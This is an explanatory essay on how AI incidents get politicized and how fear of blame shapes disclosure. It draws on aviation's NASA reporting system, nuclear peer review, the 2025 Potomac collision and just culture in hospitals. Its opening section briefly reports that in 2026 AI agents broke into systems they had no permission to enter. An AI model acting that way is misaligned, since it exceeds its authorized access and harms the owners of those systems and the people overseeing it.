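# How AI incidents become political, and what that does to learning from them

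## Incidents, blame and the decision to disclose

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Self-driving cars have killed people, chatbots have produced slurs and false accusations, and in 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into systems they had no permission to enter. Engineers want to know why incidents happen so they can prevent more of them. Politicians, companies and campaigners often want that too, but they also care whether the public concludes that the technology needs new laws, that a rival's product is worse, or that particular officials should have seen the incident coming. The company that built or ran the system usually holds most of the facts both groups need, so how much they can learn depends heavily on whether the fight over blame makes the company more or less willing to disclose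 them.

### Terms, and four kinds of conflict

An *incident* is an event in which a technology causes harm or comes close to it, as when a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, as when the robotaxi runs the same light but the crossing is empty. A *politicized incident* is one whose meaning people contest to win a wider political fight. For example, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described in 2024 how parts of the American right treated errors by overcorrected image generators, which could produce pictures of Black founding fathers, as proof that the big AI companies were "woke".

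*Safety learning* means finding the causes of an incident, sharing them with others who face the same risk, and changing practice as a result. For example, the robotaxi company traces the missed light to software that misreads signals in low sun, tells its competitors, and they all test for the fault. If it fixes its own cars and keeps quiet, its competitors' cars may still have the same defect. *Disclosure* is narrower. A company discloses an incident when it tells a regulator, a victim or the public what happened, whether fully, partly, late, or only because someone forces it to.

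A fight over an incident is partisan only when the sides are political parties, though people tend to use the word for any such fight. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines early AI laws in American states, including a 2021 Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI in pricing. The bill first set the public against industry. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations testified for it, while ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for sweeping exemptions. The fight then became partisan, and the bill passed on a straight party-line vote.

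Idaho's fight in 2019 was closer to a dispute between companies. Bail insurers backed a law to open up the algorithms that courts use to judge whether a defendant can safely go free before trial, because those algorithms threatened their business. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously. San Francisco's dispute was between city and state. Its officials objected to robotaxis that California's regulators had licensed, and Democrats ran both governments. Evidence about how party loyalty distorts blame is directly relevant to the Colorado vote but hardly relevant to San Francisco's complaint.

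### How an event becomes political

Most technical failures never reach a legislature. Political scientists use the idea of a focusing event to explain some of those that do. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 for a crisis, symbol or personal experience that draws officials' attention to a neglected problem. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls, or could fall, on an identifiable place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw.

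A near miss on a company's own servers can meet every part of the definition except the condition about simultaneous knowledge, and it cannot focus attention until someone outside the company hears of it. A company that discloses such an incident creates the focusing event itself and, to some extent, chooses its date.

Attention does not guarantee change. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many disasters fail to mobilize anyone for long, and that single events rarely lead to new policy, though accumulated experience does more often. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom produce new law, partly because rival camps flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil tanker spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents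 and responds to spills. Baumgartner (2025), introducing newer studies on crises in fields from migration to defence, likewise describes the change that follows crises as conditional and selective.

A new law does not prove that anyone has learned from an incident. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles hurricanes and floods, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the attacks gave little reason for this move, because the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well. The new emphasis on terrorism drew attention away from natural disasters and left the country less ready for them. By Birkland's account, FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks, so the reorganization cannot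 be the only cause of the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Birkland has since grown more doubtful about learning in general. In a draft conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls his earlier theory, in which events direct people to the real problem, "at best incomplete". Large events become symbols, and each side gives them whatever meaning suits its aims. Those who want change hurry to attach their proposal to the event while people are still alarmed. Those who oppose it delay until the drawbacks of acting become clear, and a company with something to admit has the same reason to delay.

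The wish to avoid blame often influences whether organizations disclose incidents. Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians work harder to escape blame than to earn credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave difficult decisions to others, or switch to the popular side. Hood's *The Blame Game* finds similar behaviour throughout government and public organizations, and classifies it by whether it involves presenting events, dividing up formal responsibility, or setting everyday operating routines. An AI company might similarly call a break-in a "test" in a press statement, use a contract to make the customer answerable for whatever an agent does, and let staff discuss failures only with a lawyer in the room.

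The contract and the rule about lawyers are in place before anything goes wrong. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish such anticipatory blame avoidance from the reactive kind that follows an event. The anticipatory kind is probably more damaging to safety learning, because an investigator can later correct a misleading press statement but can't study a record that the company deliberately avoided making.

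Hood also defends blame because it can help establish who was responsible. A company that feared no blame would have little reason to examine its own failures closely. But pressure for openness can backfire. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, looked at six British systems for regulating risk and found that only three faced substantial demands for transparency. The organizations under pressure responded in different ways, but the overall pattern was consistent with blame prevention being a high priority. The sample is small and covers regulators rather than companies, but it at least shows that asking an organization to be open can make it more careful about what it writes down.

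Once an event is public, officials and their critics compete over how to interpret it. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) describes how both sides try to escape blame, gain political strength and advance the policies they already favoured by offering competing accounts of what happened, what caused it, who was responsible and what the lesson is. After Hurricane Katrina, defenders of President George W. Bush's administration faulted Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, for at first requesting an emergency declaration when a disaster declaration was available. Bush's own homeland security secretary eventually attributed most of the trouble to FEMA. In New Orleans, the mayor and his staff had failed to carry out the city's emergency plan. These accounts are compatible, and an engineer would want all of them, but a political campaign needs only the one that suits it.

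### An experiment on party labels and blame

Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo also used Katrina to measure how far party loyalty biases such judgments. In May 2006, about nine months after the storm, they ran a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults. START, a consortium of terrorism researchers, documents the design in *Assigning Blame* (2006). Respondents ranked seven public officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. Some saw each official's party, some saw the job title, and some saw both.

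The party labels led people to blame officials of the other party. Information about the officials' jobs led them to more principled judgments, based on who had been responsible for what. Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, adds that Republicans and Democrats shifted their blame in the same direction when they learned the job titles, although they disagreed in general about the proper roles of federal and state government.

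There is reason to expect party labels to mislead voters more after a disaster than in ordinary politics. As Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014) observe in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, a party label tells a voter something about the policies a politician will support, but it is a poorer guide to how well an official performed in a crisis.

The Katrina experiment had few participants in each group, and it concerned politicians. AI companies do not stand for election, so the result applies to them only where the public links a company or its owner with a party. In those cases, the experiment suggests a modest remedy, which is to explain in any account of the incident who had which job and who could have stopped the failure. Readers then have something other than party loyalty to judge by.

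### Why early agreement on AI narrowed

Democrats and Republicans agreed on much about AI in a survey that Jacobson and colleagues emailed to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021. The survey drew 129 responses from offices in 44 states, a rate of about 2 percent, with Republicans somewhat overrepresented. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

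The disagreements were about particulars. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28 and 31 percent, so the parties barely differed.

The researchers combined the survey with four case studies of laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and identified four things that can trigger a partisan split. One is how the problem is defined. Idaho's bill on pretrial algorithms at first required proof that the tools were free of bias, and opponents disputed that the bias existed. Its Republican sponsor then redefined the problem as secrecy, dropped the requirement to prove fairness and kept public access to information about how the tools work. Both parties supported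 that version.

The choice of policy tool can have the same effect. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, though it contained no means of enforcement.

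Who testifies also matters. No academics testified on Colorado's insurance bill. A year later, six academics supported the state's bill to limit facial recognition, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. That bill won more Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The remaining trigger is the established policy field that people attach the issue to. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made legislators less likely to take their party's usual position on crime. Advocates look for the policy field where their proposal will meet the least resistance, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

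On this reading, early agreement owed a lot to vagueness. Republicans could accept a light rule because it implicitly endorsed the use of AI or held off a stricter one, while Democrats could accept it as a first step. Agreement narrowed as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbying grew more coordinated, and legislators moved from notices and consent forms to stronger measures.

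Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they could not observe any that failed because of partisanship, and their percentages should be read with caution because the response rate was 2 percent. They also studied laws rather than incidents, so applying their findings to incidents is an inference. One detail from Idaho supports it. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legislators who had opposed the bill on pretrial algorithms began to take an interest. The failure in health care became evidence in a debate about courts because the witness presented both uses of algorithms as examples of government relying on software it could not explain. The other cases suggest that the response would have split by party if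 the witness had presented the Medicaid failure as an example of racial bias.

### A simple model of disclosure

A company that knows of an incident can expect people to use it in this way, and has to decide whether to speak. The following model is a deliberate simplification. Let D be the cost of disclosing, which includes bad press, lawsuits and whatever use opponents make of the admission. Let H be the cost to the company if it hides the incident and the truth comes out anyway. Let q be the exposure probability, the chance that a hidden incident comes out by another route, such as a whistleblower, a victim or a court case. Hiding then costs q × H on average, and a company that looks only at its own expected costs discloses when

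D < q × H.

The units are arbitrary, and the numbers below only illustrate the mechanism.

| Situation | D | H | q | q × H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | disclose |
| Admitting failure becomes costlier | 40 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | conceal |
| Getting caught becomes costlier too | 40 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | disclose |

The move from the first row to the second might happen in an election year, when admissions end up in campaign advertisements. The third row might follow if an equally angry legislature set heavy penalties for concealment. Political anger can therefore push a company toward disclosure or away from it, and we can't predict which just from knowing that people are angry about an issue.

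Dividing both sides by H shows that the company discloses when q is greater than D/H. The break-even probability is 0.2 in the first row, 0.4 in the second and 0.2 again in the third. Heat that doubles both D and H leaves this ratio, and so the decision, unchanged. But heat can also raise q, since a controversial company attracts more reporters and its employees have more people to leak to. With D at 40 and H at 100, the company discloses once q passes 0.4.

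D and H may not be independent, because a company caught hiding an incident suffers the embarrassment of the incident as well as the penalty for hiding it. If H equals D plus a penalty P, the starting numbers imply that P is 80. If D then rises to 40 and P stays the same, H rises to 120 and the expected cost of hiding rises to 36. That is still less than 40, so the company still hides the incident, but the margin is smaller than in the table.

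The model assumes that the company knows what happened, which is often doubtful with AI systems because the logs may be incomplete or the failure may look like an ordinary bug. A company may also prefer not to investigate, since nobody can accuse it of hiding what it never found out. The model also leaves out partial disclosure. The robotaxi company Cruise, for instance, reported a 2023 crash to federal regulators without saying that its car had dragged the victim. A partial account may harm the company less than a full one and may lower q by making outsiders think they have the whole story, but the company could still face something close to the full H if the rest emerges.

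The most serious omission, for safety learning, is the value of the lesson to everyone else. In the second row of the table, suppose that knowledge of the fault would spare five other companies losses of 30 each. The company conceals the fault to save itself 10, and the comparison leaves out the 150 that the others would save if it disclosed. In this example, cutting D by more than 10 would be enough to lead the company to disclose. Lowering D is roughly what the Aviation Safety Reporting System does for American pilots who report their own mistakes.

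## Protected reporting in aviation and nuclear power, 1958 to 2026

American aviation took almost two decades to reach that bargain. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes safety rules and punishes people who break them. The FAA wanted pilots to report near misses, but pilots who had broken a rule in the process had good reason to keep quiet.

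The Civil Aeronautics Board, a separate body, ran a voluntary scheme for reporting near misses but later ended it. According to an FAA notice, the Board thought that after three years of reports the circumstances of near misses were so predictable that more statistics would only repeat what it already had. So a scheme that only tallies circumstances can keep receiving reports after they have stopped adding anything new.

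A later FAA scheme, which ran from 1968 to 1971, seems to make a stronger case for immunity, though the evidence has gaps. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the FAA withdrew immunity from discipline after about a year, reports of near collisions fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the scheme because it received too few reports to be useful. Eisenbraun relied on testimony that aviation groups gave to Congress in 1979 while defending immunity. The account includes no counts, and the date when immunity ended is doubtful. Pilots also had another reason to stop reporting, since many thought the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied.

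### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, attributed the crew's decision to descend to a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and to confusion over air traffic terms. According to NASA, the investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had barely avoided the same crash on the same approach six weeks earlier.

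United had told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that nobody had a way to pass such details on to pilots at other airlines. The lesson was lost without United having to hide anything.

The NTSB recommended an incident reporting system, and the FAA started one in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA offered to waive discipline for people who reported, but most aviation organizations opposed the program because they did not trust the agency. The FAA then turned to NASA as an "honest broker". NASA employed researchers who studied human error in flying, and it had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened under NASA's management on April 15, 1976.

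Since the FAA had already offered to waive discipline in 1975, the change in who received the reports probably explains much of the difference. To win over the aviation organizations, the FAA also agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. An analyst who can't see the model will struggle to notice that one type of aircraft keeps failing in the same way. NASA's later alerts did name models, including a Boeing 747-100 with a faulty autopilot gyroscope.

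### What happens to a report

Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew, passengers and anyone else who takes part in or sees an unsafe event may report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes how the system worked when it opened.

The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for identifying details. NASA staff first check each report for accidents and crimes. They forward accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. In the first three months they forwarded twelve accident reports and no reports of crimes.

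An analyst then reads the report and may telephone the reporter for more detail, which is why the form asks for a name. When the account is complete, the analyst removes the strip, sends it back to the reporter as proof of filing, and deletes anything else that could identify the person. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours of receiving the report. It kept a separate file of dates, times, places and types of event so that it could answer the FAA's questions about immunity, and destroyed each entry 46 days after the event. About 99 percent of the first 1,464 reports included the reporter's identity, which suggests people trusted NASA with their names from the beginning.

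Researchers can then use the stripped report. If it points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. Anyone can search a public database of selected reports, and NASA prints excerpts in its monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who wants a similar system for AI, describes a typical report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. Another radio call drowned out part of an instruction to "remain clear" of busy airspace. Accascina understood it as permission to enter and briefly crossed a corner of the airspace. No harm resulted, but the same wording could mislead another pilot with worse consequences.

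### The fight over immunity

At first, one report protected everyone involved in the event. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had filed, and if someone had, the FAA took no disciplinary action. The protection did not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA could also punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it had evidence from another source. Hospitals later made a similar distinction between protected and punishable conduct, which they called just culture.

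In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end immunity for people who filed safety reports and keep only their anonymity. He had serious reasons. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline was giving its pilots blank report forms and telling them to file one whenever they thought they might have come close to a violation. Bond also said the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports described.

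Pilots' and controllers' groups objected at once, and a House subcommittee held a hearing. Its chairman, John Burton, replied that about 28 percent of the blocked enforcement actions had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time. He found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. Much of the damage therefore had little to do with immunity itself.

The compromise they reached that year narrowed the waiver to the person who files. That person must prove they filed within ten days, and the FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension. Under the current terms set out by NASA, the violation must also be inadvertent, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover events that raise questions about whether the person is competent or qualified to fly.

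Reporting kept growing anyway, from more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to 32,000 a year by 1997 and generally more than 10,000 a month now. A limited immunity was evidently enough to keep people reporting. But some of the growth may be duplication. Eisenbraun expected more reports per event after 1979, because each crew member now needs a separate report to get protection.

### What the reports led to

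Even an honest count of reports is a poor measure of safety, and officials can misuse it. In 1981 the government dismissed three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA then often cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. The count came from the FAA's own database, which was separate from NASA's. A consumer group obtained the raw reports and found many that had never reached the database. Moore (1987) relates in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA later raised its count for 1984 from 299 to 589.

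In the mid-1980s the press made the opposite mistake, treating a rise in near-collision reports as evidence that safety was declining. Yet 1985 had the second-lowest number of midair collisions in 20 years. More traffic and a new emphasis on reporting could both have increased the number of reports.

The alerts are more informative, because their recipients reply. NASA issued 130 in its first three months and had received 108 replies by mid-August 1976. In 70 of those cases someone had acted on the problem or planned to, though in 19 of those 70 the work had begun before the alert arrived. In one early success, a pilot flying at night near Las Vegas reported that controllers had directed the aircraft over high ground at 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. NASA had already received a similar report. It told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

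NASA has now issued about 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280, compared with one for every 11 in the first three months. Repeated reports of a hazard can still show how common it is. NASA also uses the reports in research, and says they contributed considerably to the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments.

Some reports also lead people to work around a problem instead of fixing it. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes a pilot who landed with the wheels up because noise-cancelling headphones had masked the warning horn. The pilot suggested uncovering one ear for landing, which would not have fixed the headphones. A contributor to Britain's equivalent scheme had complained that flying with one ear uncovered was itself a significant risk.

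### Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 1997 freedom of information law forced its civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 parliament voted unanimously to make reporting compulsory, prohibit officials from disclosing reports, and bar prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it.

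Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records that flight reports then rose by more than 75 percent. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24 percent of them on air traffic, including many of a type that nobody had previously reported. Parliament made reporting mandatory at the same time as it protected people who reported, so the increase cannot show which change mattered more. The fall in reports in 1998 is better evidence that exposure deters people from reporting, since it followed a loss of confidentiality without any new duty to report.

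Some evidence suggests that Denmark also learned from the extra reports. They revealed many cases where an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority began a campaign in autumn 2002. Its analysts found that the problem was mainly in leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported runway incursions in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9. The campaign may have caused the early rise by encouraging people to report. The later fall probably reflects a real improvement, because overall reporting did not collapse and averaged about 3,700 reports a year. However, the numbers of incursions are small, and Christensen does not adjust them for the amount of flying.

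As a result, journalists and the public lost access to the reports and instead got anonymized annual summaries, which until 2003 contained mainly statistics.

Dutch prosecutors made reporting more dangerous when they took three air traffic controllers to court over a near miss and won convictions. On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew that had been cleared for take-off began its run in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway, and stopped in time. Flight Safety Foundation's *Rejected Takeoff Prevents Runway Collision After System of ATC Defenses Fails* (2001) reports that investigators found controllers had misinterpreted the 747's position and direction on the ground radar.

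According to FlightGlobal, the Dutch air traffic agency said its controllers reported half as many incidents after the prosecution. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* gives the same figure for the years of the legal proceedings. Neither account includes annual counts, and both may rely on the agency's own statement, so it is more certain that reporting fell than that it halved. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had seen no similar fall elsewhere.

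The content of the reports also changed. Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, writes that controllers kept reporting, but only incidents they felt comfortable about, where a report would harm nobody. Houtman had worked for the Dutch aviation police and then for the air traffic agency, and was openly uneasy about such prosecutions. But if this description is right, the missing reports were mostly about people's mistakes, and the agency lost more than half of what it could have learned. The Dutch responded by having a judge, advised by an industry panel, decide whether a prosecutor may pursue such a case.

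It is harder to say whether flying in Europe became less safe. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol later said that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. The improvement it described was partly better compliance with Eurocontrol's own requirements, which does not measure how many accidents were avoided.

### When American airlines stopped their own programmes

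Many American airlines had meanwhile set up a second form of protected reporting. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a team of airline, union and FAA representatives, and the team recommends improvements. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), more than 70 operators had nearly 170 such programmes at the end of 2008. Because an airline, unlike NASA, can fire a pilot, this protection also depends on relations between the company and its union.

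Levin reported in *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program* that Delta halted its pilots' self-reporting programme in November 2006 and Comair suspended its own in October 2008. American Airlines soon followed. According to NBC DFW, the pilots' union at American accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, and wanted stronger job protection. The FAA's acting head and several safety experts accused both companies and unions of letting bargaining interfere with safety, and the NTSB (2008) publicly expressed concern.

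American Airlines and its pilots' union restored their programme in March 2009, and the Flight Safety Foundation called it the last big one to return. Pilots could still report to NASA during the suspensions. There seems to be no published count of the reports the airlines lost, and nobody has linked an accident to the suspensions. The episode is good evidence that disputes over discipline can stop a programme, but we can't tell from it how much learning the airlines lost.

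### Peer review and secrecy in nuclear power

The nuclear industry had a near miss similar to United's. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach them. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

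A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny urged the industry to set its own safety standards and check that companies met them. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The teams watch the operators at work, grade the plant, and report to the company's senior executives, but INPO does not publish the grades. It also collects accounts of failures and circulates the lessons among its members.

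INPO lets companies admit a weakness with little public consequence, but they still face pressure within the industry to fix it. Executives face criticism from their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Every company also knows that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

This did not always work. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant changed little until 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found a large cavity that acid had eaten into the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the regulator had missed it. American plants have had far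 fewer unplanned shutdowns since 1980, but regulation also became stricter and training improved in the same period, so the decline cannot be credited to INPO alone.

The Soviet Union also kept nuclear incidents confidential, but it had no comparable system of peer review and no strong independent regulator. In 1975 a reactor at Leningrad, of the type later used at Chernobyl, suffered a local power surge that damaged its fuel. Operators at other plants did not get a proper account of the causes. In 1983 tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, revealed a worse fault. Lowering the control rods from their highest position to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. The designers discussed remedies with other organizations but did not put them in place, and the operating instructions did not make the danger clear.

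On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor pressed the emergency shutdown button with almost all the control rods raised, and the reactor exploded. Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and a court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first largely accepted the official account. In 1992 they revised their view, giving much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to act on earlier warnings. State secrecy had kept the exposure probability, q, close to zero, so before the explosion the designers had little to lose by staying silent.

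### The 2025 collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The next day, while crews were still recovering bodies, President Donald Trump suggested that diversity hiring at the FAA was partly to blame. When reporters asked how he could know, he said it was common sense. Some Democrats pointed to the new administration's freeze on federal hiring. Investigators had barely begun work, and neither side had evidence that its explanation applied to this crash.

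The NTSB conducted the inquiry. Congress charges it with establishing the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country, its chairwoman said in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The board cannot fine anyone or change rules. Airlines, manufacturers and unions lend it experts, but only its members decide the cause. By law, no more than three of the five members may belong to the same political party, and people suing for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence. The board sends its recommendations to bodies such as the FAA, which must reply but may reject them.

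These rules give the board some distance from politics but don't protect it completely. In May 2025, while the investigation was still under way, the White House dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat.

In March 2025, before its final report, the board warned of the danger. It announced that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data to see how often this was happening. The board urged it to stop helicopters from using the route when aircraft were using the runway concerned, and the FAA closed that stretch of the route within days.

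In January 2026 NTSB staff presented 74 findings, and the board made 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and two federal departments, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The board found that the collision happened because the FAA placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not regularly review routes and the available data, and did not act on earlier recommendations. It did not name diversity hiring as a cause. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists other factors, including a blocked radio transmission to the helicopter, an Army crew flying above the published altitude, and the limits of both aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment.

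The board therefore reached its own conclusions despite the president's claim, and the most urgent change came quickly. The other changes needed more time, and some needed action by Congress. A February 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026) would have the FAA form a committee to develop requirements for better collision-avoidance systems. A later House text, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), includes sections on an annual review of helicopter route charts and a system for notifying people of close encounters and analysing the data.

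## Punishment, protection and publicity in medicine, workplaces and computer security, 1994 to 2026

Many hospitals have tried to copy the immunity that American pilots get for reporting their own mistakes. Immunity is harder to arrange in medicine because an error often injures a particular patient, whose family may reasonably want an explanation, compensation or a prosecution.

### The case for just culture, and its critics

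*Just culture* is the rule that an organization punishes recklessness and concealment but not honest mistakes. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, wrote the best-known book on it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reached similar conclusions from studying accidents in software-controlled systems.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that Leveson treats an operator's error as a product of the environment in which it occurs, so preventing similar errors means changing that environment. If a nurse picks the wrong drug because a hospital's drug cabinet lists two similarly named drugs side by side, firing the nurse does not stop the next one from making the same mistake.

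Dekker adds that investigators suffer from hindsight bias. They know how the event ended, so they look for what the operator did wrong and pay too little attention to why it seemed sensible at the time. The operators can best explain that, but they have little reason to if explaining may get them fired. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* calls blame "the enemy of safety" for this reason.

Dekker acknowledges a weakness in the rule. Its outcome depends a good deal on who judges whether an act was an honest mistake or a reckless one. A manager may want to protect the hospital, and a prosecutor may know little about nursing.

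Some doctors think hospitals took the idea too far. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, both prominent in the patient safety movement, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that hospitals should penalize staff for knowingly ignoring established safety rules. Their main example was hand-washing, which many clinicians still skipped after hospitals had made it easy. They proposed penalties such as a week's suspension from patient care. Strictly, this is compatible with just culture, since repeatedly ignoring a known rule isn't an honest mistake, but it suggests that some hospitals had stopped punishing anything.

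Other critics worry about patients' families. In 2017 England set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch to find the causes of medical accidents without assigning blame. The government proposed a "safe space", in which the branch would not routinely pass its interviews to regulators or the police. Opponents feared that this would deny families a full explanation or the chance of legal redress. Macrae (2018), in *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning*, replied that the branch would still publish a thorough report, hospitals would still have to tell families the truth, and prosecutors could still gather their own evidence.

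That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a witness may tell the safety investigator something that a family's lawyer would never discover. Macrae also held a part-time post at the branch. A new body replaced the branch in 2023, and the law protects what witnesses tell it, although the High Court can order disclosure.

### What staff say about punishment

Hospital staff often expect punishment for mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality runs a survey on 12 topics, including whether hospitals hold mistakes against their staff. In its 2018 report on 630 hospitals, an average of only 47 percent of answers on this topic were favorable, the lowest score of the 12. Macrae cites a similar figure from the 2017 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in which 45 percent believed their organization treated people fairly after a safety incident.

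These surveys measure beliefs, but *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* comes closer to measuring behaviour, with data on 291 staff at a hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of being a frequent reporter were about 70 percent lower among staff who feared a legal penalty than among those who did not. The estimate is imprecise (the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.13 to 0.82), and because staff were surveyed only once, the study can't show that the fear came first.

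*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) helps explain how fear affects reporting from day to day, using interviews with 15 laboratory workers and 5 people from aviation. Twelve of the laboratory workers said that staff reported only serious incidents, and only two worked where managers encouraged reporting. One interviewee described a colleague who retrieved HIV samples without the required goggles. The vials burst and drops got into the colleague's eyes, but the colleague needed a lot of persuasion to tell the supervisor.

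The workers also complained about paperwork, new rules after every report, and employers that demanded zero incidents, so blame was not the only deterrent to reporting. Their answers may not be typical, because the researcher recruited them through personal contacts.

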